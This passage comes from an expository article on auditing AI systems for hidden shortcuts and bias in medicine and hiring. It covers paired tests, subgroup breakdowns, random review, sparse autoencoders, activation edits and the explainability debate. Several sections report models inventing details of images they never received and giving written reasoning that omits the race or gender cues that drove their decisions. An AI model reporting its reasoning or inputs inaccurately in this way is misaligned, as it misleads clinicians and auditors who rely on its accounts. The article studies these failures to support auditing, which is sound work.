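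Both audits can be right about what they measured, because one counted changed answers and the other mainly compared averages, which can be equal even if many individual answers change. But Young and Matthews also counted changes, and found that describing a different patient typically changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. This makes it more likely that much of the 20.3% was noise, though the two audits used different models and questions. Neither audit tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

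Responses differed much more between models than between patients. For the White man in the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 12B chose the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. A full-precision copy of Gemma 3 12B on an online service chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' computer. The two copies also used different software, so compression may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't rely on someone else's audit of a model with the same name.

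### Names, résumés and forced choices

A model may answer more cautiously when a patient's race is stated than when only a name suggests it. Young and Matthews therefore also ran cases in which only a name indicated race. In the cases they wrote themselves, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than the White man's, but the size of the gap depended on which of two names the White man had. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's.

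If the researchers had used only the name Greg Baker, they might have concluded that the model underrated White men's pain. A name can also suggest someone's age, social class or region, so an auditor should see an effect with several names before attributing it to race. The difference between the two names was tiny, and the researchers did not test whether it was due to chance.

Language models can often infer an applicant's ethnic background from a résumé without a name. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney, with no names and English as the only listed language. The versions differed in a section on community activities and interests. Nine language models asked to infer each applicant's ethnic background were right 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy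 ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

A recruiter who deletes the name from a résumé and sees no change in the model's recommendation could draw the wrong conclusion, because the model might still be responding to a cultural association or a sport mentioned further down. To test for such proxies, the recruiter would have to change those details too, and might not think of all of them.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés, points out that being able to infer someone's background isn't the same as discriminating. In Chen and Xiao's test, any common difference between the scores of minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

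Yet a different test, which made the models choose between two of these résumés, appeared to show severe bias because the models mostly picked whichever came first. They selected minority applicants at only 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie, and the apparent gap disappeared. An auditor who forces a choice should at least show every pair in both orders.

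The form of the question also mattered in lending. Young and Matthews describe an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the audit's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, but asking for a rating instead of a ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

### Irrelevant wording

Paired tests can also vary the wording and formatting of a patient's message. According to MIT News, Abinitha Gourabathina was swapping the gender in patients' notes when she noticed that formatting errors, such as extra white space, also changed models' answers. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) then tested typos, extra spaces, and colourful or uncertain language in patients' messages, as well as changes to gender. Medical Economics reports that the study tested four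 models on cases from oncology, dermatology and general medicine.

Such a test doesn't show whether a doctor would have changed the advice too. To find out, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave rewritten cases to ten doctors and five models. They decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed a visit, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original case.

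On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Rewriting the cases in a more colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. Random variation alone shouldn't lower average accuracy, because rerunning the original cases should give about the same score.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medicine, though. A patient who sounds more frightened may seem more ill, and a good doctor might respond to that. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice for both versions:

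| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 points |

The researchers selected cases on which most physicians did not change their minds, so the physicians were bound to look consistent, and the table isn't a fair comparison between them and the models. It does show that some models became much less accurate even when most physicians saw no reason to change the advice. All five models are now old, and the differences between them are a reason to test whichever model is in use.

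The results of a wording test can also depend on who classifies the answers. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had several AI judges mark whether the same answers recommended seeing a doctor. When a message lacked detail, one judge found a statistically significant increase in a model's recommendations to see a doctor, while another found a statistically significant decrease. The judges' average agreement score was 0.118, little better than chance. The judges were small models, and stronger ones would probably agree more often, but an auditor should still check some classifications by hand.

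### Taking the image away

An auditor can ask a model that reads X-rays the same question with and without the X-ray. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks that use images or videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they kept the most on medical benchmarks.

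The models rarely gave any sign that something was missing. In a separate test, the researchers sent 200 questions about images without attaching the images. All the models tested confidently described visual details, which the researchers call mirages, more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often included urgent conditions in its answers, such as heart attacks and melanoma. A doctor whose upload failed could therefore get a detailed report on an image the model never received.

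To test how well the questions could be answered without the images, researchers trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it outscored the leading image models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the correct ones. Nobody could have told from its answers and explanations that it had never seen an X-ray.

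The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, but they may still have used the images when they had them. Part of that accuracy comes from guessing. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images would keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Some questions may also be answerable from either the text or the image, so a correct answer without the image doesn't show that the model ignored the image when it had it. Asadi and colleagues accept that models sometimes use images.

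Researchers tried to isolate the questions that need an image by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without one. This cut a microscopy benchmark from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter probably left questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, so the 15.4% may understate how well the model reads images.

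The same comparison can help with individual answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) explains that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model used its image, so the paper compares that answer with the one the model gives without the image. If the two match, the model may not have needed the image, though it may still have used it.

A blank image is an easy test, and developers can train a model to pass it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that eliminated mirages on blank images, though the trained model sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images. Some mirages also remained when the model was given a real image of the right kind from a different question. A hospital should therefore also test the model by attaching another patient's X-ray.

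### Breaking results down by group or site

A breakdown uses recommendations that a system has already made, so nobody has to edit a case. The auditor records each recommendation along with the person's group, the site and the facts that ought to matter. The auditor then calculates how often each group gets a particular recommendation, and finally compares people with similar relevant facts.

Skipping that last comparison can be misleading. Suppose an AI system recommends job applicants for interview:

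| | With relevant experience | Without it | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 of 300 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Group B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

The 30-point gap disappears once the auditor compares applicants with the same experience. The company should still ask whether the job requires that experience, since the requirement excludes more of group B. If a gap had remained, it might have been due to a qualification that nobody recorded. A breakdown therefore gives weaker evidence of cause than a paired test, but it uses real applicants, so it doesn't depend on an auditor's edits being realistic.

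It also needs many cases. The number required in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two groups' true rates. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 60% and 50%, n is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. With only 100 in each, the test would miss the difference about 70% of the time. For rates of 55% and 50%, n rises to about 1,560.

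A paired test can need far fewer cases if the model is consistent, though random variation in its answers can eliminate this advantage. Suppose changing one detail alters the recommendation for 10% of patients, always in the same direction, and the model otherwise repeats its answers exactly. About 80 pairs would then give the same 80% power, because six changes in one direction and none in the other are enough for statistical significance.

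Breakdowns by site work the same way. In the earlier invented example of two hospitals, the rule that relied on portable scanners scored 98% at one and 60% at the other, so comparing them would have exposed a problem that didn't show in the first hospital's average. This comparison requires known diagnoses, and a gap could have other causes, such as sicker patients at one site. If a misleading pattern exists at every site, as the link between asthma and survival probably did, the breakdown will show no gap.

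### Randomly reviewing outputs that passed

Paired tests and breakdowns both depend on someone suspecting the right feature. An auditor who tests only race, sex and insurance won't discover that a model responds to the day of the week. Testing every combination of details isn't practical, because 20 details form 190 pairs and many more larger combinations.

A hospital can run a random review without first suspecting a particular spurious correlation. It draws a random sample from the outputs that have passed and gives the cases to a reviewer who has not seen the AI's recommendations. The reviewer writes down what they would recommend and why, then compares this with the AI's answer. Where the two differ, the reviewer looks for unusual features of the case that might explain the difference, even if the AI's answer is acceptable.

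The sample has to be random because people tend to investigate only failures, as the researchers did in the NHS medication study.

The chance of finding at least one separating case depends on how common such cases are and how often the reviewer recognises them:

chance = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

Here s is the share of passed outputs that come from separating cases, d is the chance that the reviewer notices one, and n is the number of cases reviewed. If 2% of the cases are separating, the results are:

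| Cases reviewed | Reviewer notices every separating case | Reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

A monthly review of 30 cases would therefore be more likely than not to contain no separating case. If a reviewer finds none in 150 cases, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 2%, or 4% if the reviewer notices only half of them.

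A reviewer may notice fewer than half of the separating cases. The original review may already have removed outputs where the shortcut led to a breach of the criteria, leaving mostly cases where the AI's answer looks fine. In the interpreter example, 380 of the 1,000 prescriptions came from separating cases, but a reviewer who preferred one week to two might attribute each one to a difference of opinion. If separating cases make up 2% of the sample and the reviewer recognises only one in 20, reviewing 150 cases gives a 14% chance of finding at least one.

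Once someone suspects a particular feature, choosing cases deliberately works much better than reviewing random ones. A radiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on portable scanners could select portable scans of patients with clear lungs, all of which would be separating cases. Random review is most useful before anyone suspects a feature, when an odd recommendation can suggest which detail to change in a paired test.

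## Can examining the model's internals reveal the correlation?

Examining the internals can reveal the correlation if someone has access to the model and can recognise the shortcut. Classifiers that give the same outputs on the ambiguous cases can still work differently inside, so examining them could expose a shortcut even without cases where their outputs differ. This worked in one small experiment, but results on realistic medical tasks have been weaker.

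### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers. If the model uses a shortcut, these numbers contain it, but a single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so people can rarely tell what it means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of patterns, called features:

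x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the original list, each d is a feature's pattern, and each z is how active that feature is. Most of the z's are 0. In the standard version, researchers train the autoencoder to minimise:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoders rewrote each list of 2,304 numbers using roughly 80 to 320 of 73,728 available features.

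Training doesn't attach meanings to the features, so a person or another language model labels each one by reading the texts that activate it most. A feature that is active on "she", "her" and "actress" would probably get the label "female". A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers can also switch it off, by setting its z to 0, and see whether the output changes.

### Finding a gender shortcut without separating cases

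Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether a person could find and remove a shortcut when every labelled case was ambiguous. They trained a simple classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

They then applied a method they call SHIFT:

1. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies, and kept the 67 most influential.
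2. They read the texts that most activated each feature, and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off.
3. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, because these seemed to concern gender.
4. They switched those 55 off.
5. They retrained the final layer on the same ambiguous biographies.

To measure the result, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender and profession point to the same answer in half of these biographies and to different answers in the other half. The two accuracies they report therefore determine how often the classifier got the profession right in each half, which the last two columns give:

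| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession right, ambiguous half | Profession right, separating half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Final layer also retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The edited and retrained classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data. The original classifier did best on the ambiguous half, so a developer who compared the four classifiers only on that half would have chosen the one that relied most on gender.

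The same method didn't work with neurons, the individual numbers inside the model, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used labels from the balanced set to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 75.5% of the time. Switching off 55 features chosen with those labels gave 88.5%, no better than when people chose the features by judgement.

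Marks and colleagues point out that SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. But they created this one themselves, so they knew what it was when they read the features. A test with people who didn't know the shortcut would have been more convincing, especially since explanations of image classifiers helped people much less when nobody had warned them about shortcuts.

Another objection is that the texts used to label the features may have included cases where the two rules differ, even though nobody had marked them with the right answers. The texts came from The Pile, a huge collection of general text that presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors. Samuel Marks, who led the work, doubts that this mattered. Some features were active only on female pronouns, and Marks expects that the ambiguous biographies alone would have shown this about as clearly. Those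 biographies couldn't strictly have ruled out a feature that responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse, but Marks considers that hypothesis rather crazy. Marks accepts that such possibilities could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler shortcuts.

Marks is making a prediction, not reporting a result. But a hospital usually has plenty of unlabelled notes and lacks cases with verified answers, so a method that needs only the notes would still be useful.

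A more serious limit is that SHIFT relies on a person being able to tell the unwanted features from the wanted ones easily. Marks expects it to fail completely when they can't. Suppose one classifier detects true statements and another detects statements that clever people believe. A feature for "true" and a feature for "believed by clever people" would be active on nearly the same texts, so labelling them would be as hard as telling the classifiers apart by their outputs.

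In medical software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, a feature for "very ill" might look much like one for "receives a lot of care". In a classifier meant to assess the lungs, a feature for "portable scanner" would be far easier to spot, because that task doesn't require knowing the type of scanner.

### A race feature in clinical notes

The closest medical test gave mixed results. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examined two Gemma-2 models as they read hospital discharge summaries, and looked for the features inside the models that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

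In both models, the most predictive feature was active on phrases such as "African American". It was also active on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A doctor could not have seen this association by reading the models' answers.

To find out whether the feature could affect answers, the researchers turned it up and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race, another example of an explanation that leaves out something that influenced the answer.

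These large effects don't show how much race matters when the model runs unmodified. The researchers had chosen the strength of the change partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature was also active on cocaine and incarceration, so turning it up may have conveyed more than race.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried switching race features off. This worked fairly well when they asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. For cocaine abuse, switching the features off reduced the share of invented patients who were Black from 88% to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%.

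Switching off race features worked much less well on tasks closer to real practice, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition. Stating a different race in otherwise identical cases significantly shifted the models' leaning towards "yes" or "no" in all five comparisons. Switching off seven race features in one model and nine in the other had no effect on this racial gap in three comparisons and reduced it slightly in two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four comparisons but over-corrected in the fifth.

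The researchers suggest that, in complex cases, information about race may be spread across many features that also carry clinical meaning. Switching all of those off would also remove some of the clinical information. An auditor who looked only at the race features could have concluded that race hardly affected these answers, even though the paired test showed that it did affect them.

The features' existing labels were also unreliable in this setting. One feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on text about heart valve replacements, and another labelled as being about highways was active on the word "bypass". The researchers had to relabel the features using clinical notes.

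### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with a simpler kind of internal edit. They gave language models real résumés, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

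With short, simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White applicants and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The bias persisted when the researchers removed language about diversity from one company's description.

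The added details interacted in ways an auditor could hardly have predicted. With one company's description, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. A company that ran a paired test with a simplified prompt could have cleared a model that was biased in use.

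Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the correlation. The researchers searched it for relevant words and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning mentioned neither.

For the internal edit, the researchers did not need a sparse autoencoder. They ran the model on invented cases that differed in race, averaged its internal activity for each group, and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction along which the groups differ. They then edited the activity at every layer and every word:

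edited activity = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activity, u is the direction, v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If activity along u averaged 3 for White applicants and 5 for Black applicants, the edit would set it to 4 for everyone. The researchers made the same kind of edit for gender.

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in the four open models they edited. The edits also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

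The edit also worked when résumés had no names and only a college suggested the applicant's race. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so the gap could have had another cause. But the edit was based on race in unrelated, invented cases and still removed most of the gap, which makes race a more likely cause.

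This method can't discover an unknown shortcut, because someone has to name race or gender before calculating the averages. It also may not always transfer to new prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed only about half of the racial bias and generalised poorly. When someone already suspects an attribute, a paired test with realistic prompts is a simpler way to detect bias, and the edit is mainly useful for reducing it.

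### What dermatologists saw in generated images

Doctors can also help identify what an image classifier relies on. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. Two were consumer smartphone apps, and one was an early version of a product later approved in Europe.

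For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to turn a photograph of a skin lesion into two realistic versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The training discouraged changes that didn't affect the classifier's output, so any visible difference between the two versions was a clue to what the classifier used. Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed.

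Every classifier relied partly on sensible signs, most commonly how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole image was. Hair might hint at where on the body a lesion is, so its relevance is debatable. Relying on a pink tint is harder to defend, because the tint can come from the lighting or the camera.

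The researchers tested the effect of the tint by changing the colour of 20,260 images and rerunning the classifiers. Pinker images got lower melanoma scores from one classifier and higher scores from another, as the generated pairs had suggested. This was a paired test, but the researchers didn't have to guess what to change, because the dermatologists had already noticed the tint. They couldn't confirm most of the other findings this way because there was no reliable method for changing features such as a lesion's pigment pattern without changing anything else.

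A heatmap would probably have missed the tint. Su-In Lee, one of the researchers, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps show which region of an image mattered, but signs in dermatology often overlap or differ only in texture and tone.

The dermatologists in the audit can report only differences that they notice and can describe, so they could miss a pattern that means nothing to a human. The generator may also change several features at once. Some of the "malignant" versions had darker surrounding skin, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be worrying, but a developer would need to know which it was to fix the problem.

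### How reliable are the features?

Recent work gives good reason to be cautious about sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they recover the right features, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones. A shortcut that affects few patients, such as one triggered by a rare note in the record, could easily be missed.

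The researchers also made autoencoders for real language models in which some parts stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. These did almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Do the labels predict when features are active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can a few features identify a known concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can edits change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

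A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Some features may still be meaningful. In the biography experiment, the balanced set provided separate evidence that the 55 features mattered.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the benchmark derived from that experiment, using artificial data for which a perfect autoencoder was available. The benchmark ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. On a real model, scores sometimes fell as training continued. Chanin recommends not using the benchmark, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a vendor's high score on it for removing spurious correlations. The paper also cites findings that ordinary logistic regression identified concepts better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, and that only about 30% of features reappeared when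 researchers retrained an autoencoder with a different random seed.

Training an autoencoder on more data makes its features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder was 2% after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Other research they cite suggests that the unstable features carry little information, so the low match rates may matter less than they seem. Still, an auditor who finds a suspicious feature should check that it reappears in a second autoencoder.

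Even a clearly labelled feature can be inactive when it should be active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with clear meanings, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the texts that failed to activate a feature resembled the originals. The problem was worse in autoencoders with more features.

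Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "needs an interpreter" and sees that it is inactive for a patient. The model could still have used information about the interpreter, through a different feature or through activity that the autoencoder didn't capture. Failing to find a suspicious feature is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no shortcut. If the auditor does find one, that is a good reason to run a paired test.

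### Who has the access

All of these audits need access to more than the model's answers. A sparse autoencoder needs the model's internal activity, and an edit must change that activity while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks found bias in commercial models but tested their edit only on open ones, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download. Generating altered images can require similar access. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a newer method for retinal scans that uses calculations inside the classifier to guide each change.

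Developers don't always grant this access. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to audit other well-known skin classifiers, but the developers declined to share the weights.

For small open models, computing power is less of an obstacle. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single high-end chip to train each autoencoder, and Ahsan and Wallace used ones that other researchers had already published. Expert time may be the larger obstacle, since someone has to label features from clinical notes or compare thousands of images. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could commission this work, but one that uses a commercial model through an online service would have to persuade the developer to do the audit or let an outsider do it. If the developer refuses, the hospital can still run paired tests, which only require submitting cases to the model.

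## If an output is acceptable, does it matter how it was reached?

How a model reached an acceptable recommendation usually doesn't matter to the patient being treated, since the right drug works whatever the reason for recommending it. The reason matters more to the next patient, who may get the wrong drug because of it, and to anyone who wants to know why a decision went against them. Ethicists disagree about whether these concerns call for explanations or just for better testing. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

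### Is a good test record enough?

Holm (2023) defines the two main positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the validation view, a doctor can justifiably use an opaque system's output if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the explanation view, the doctor must have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

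The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for the validation view in 2019. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues that doctors often know little about the causes of disease and routinely make decisions they can't fully explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it stabilises mood, because trials showed that it works. A convincing theory can also be wrong. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would stop cancer from returning. Trials later showed that patients did as well after less drastic operations.

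London also warns that preferring a less accurate model can harm patients. If an opaque model finds 95 of 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 90, choosing the explainable one leaves five more patients undiagnosed. Blackman and Veerapen point out that explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can't beat the best model overall. But the two could be equally good, so there may not always be a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off.

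*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) defends validation by arguing that current explanations can mislead doctors about individual patients. For example, a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not what the classifier detected there. Holm notes that doctors tend to assume it detected whatever they would have found important themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous testing, both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. The earlier evidence that models' stated reasons often omit what influenced their outputs supports this caution.

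The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, however. In another passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, the philosopher Thomas Grote points out that the results of a drug trial usually carry over to other hospitals, while an AI system can fail at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

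A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to that choice, even without knowing how the drug works. Berman Chan, whom the review also quotes, observes that a doctor using an opaque model doesn't know this. The difference is crucial for catching shortcuts, because a doctor who knows the reasons for a prescription can recognize a bad one, such as the patient's postcode, without understanding the drug's mechanism.

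In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) accept that explanations can't replace testing, but argue that developers can use them to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They prefer to compare AI to X-ray machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because operators need to know how the machines can fail.

A further objection is that testing a model alone doesn't show how well people will decide with its help. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those whose AI system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. A defender of validation can answer this by testing the recruiters and the system together. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results after all this,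 nobody can object to it on the basis of results alone.

### What does a patient need to know?

Holm bases the case for explanations on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose a treatment together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. If the patient asks why this would be better than the alternatives, the doctor can only say that the system is very accurate. Holm argues that this isn't enough for an informed choice.

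The patient's values also matter. Someone might reject the most effective treatment because it would prevent them from doing something they love, and the model's accuracy can't determine whether that choice is right. But this doesn't show that the prediction needs an explanation, because the doctor and patient could still weigh an unexplained prediction, along with other facts, against what the patient cares about.

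Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes rely on a system without an explanation, simply because it has a good record. Cinà and colleagues are more concerned with human control. They argue that a doctor can often judge an explanation when the inputs have clear meanings. For example, a doctor who is told that a prediction depended on a patient's weight and blood sugar can consider whether that makes sense. They accept that this is harder with images, where a highlighted kidney doesn't show that the system recognised a kidney.

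Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor who has other knowledge about the treatment can use it to explain the recommendation to the patient, while a doctor who has none couldn't judge the model's explanation anyway. They add that patients already consent to treatment without knowing the cause of their illness, and cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

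This dilemma overlooks the common case of a doctor who couldn't have ranked the treatments alone but could recognise a bad reason for the ranking. A surgeon may not know which of two operations offers a particular patient the better chance, but would immediately object to the model choosing one because of the brand of scanner. To raise that objection, the surgeon needs to know what the model relied on.

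An explanation can help only if it includes the factor that matters. Holm defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the ideal gas law, which ignores many details of real gases but still helps people understand them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximate explanations can help doctors justify their decisions. However, if the model relied on the brand of scanner, an explanation that cites the size of the tumour and omits the scanner leaves out what the surgeon needed to know. It would help the surgeon justify the decision, but it would also make the model's reliance on the scanner harder to detect.

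### Which decisions need a reason?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision itself and the harm it could do, not on whether an AI made it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. By the same reasoning, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, but a system that plays the board game Go needn't explain its moves.

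Robbins writes that what needs explaining is "the result of the process—not the process itself". The result determines whether anyone owes a reason, and when they do, it has to be the reason behind the decision. Robbins explicitly rejects the idea that a good result excuses a bad reason. Someone could make the best available chess move because it made the board look balanced, and nobody should then take their advice on the next move. An algorithm could also correctly label someone a dangerous criminal because of their race, but their race would not justify the label.

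Robbins then argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if people know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require an explanation.

This claim is too strong, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing down all the good ones. A radiologist knows that a portable scanner isn't a sign of pneumonia but couldn't write a complete set of rules for finding pneumonia in an X-ray. Explanations could help the radiologist reject a classifier that relies on the type of scanner, even though no ordinary program could replace a good classifier.

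Robbins allows opaque systems in medicine where the risk is low. One example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that if the software misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. Robbins acknowledges in a footnote the concern that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software finds one.

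The same problem affects Robbins's other medical example, a classifier for skin moles. Robbins considers it low-risk because labeling a mole malignant leads only to a biopsy. But the classifier could also label a melanoma harmless, and a doctor who would otherwise have ordered a biopsy might not. This is a real possibility, given how often wrong advice changed clinicians' answers in the experiments described earlier.

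### Is an opaque model like a clinical guideline?

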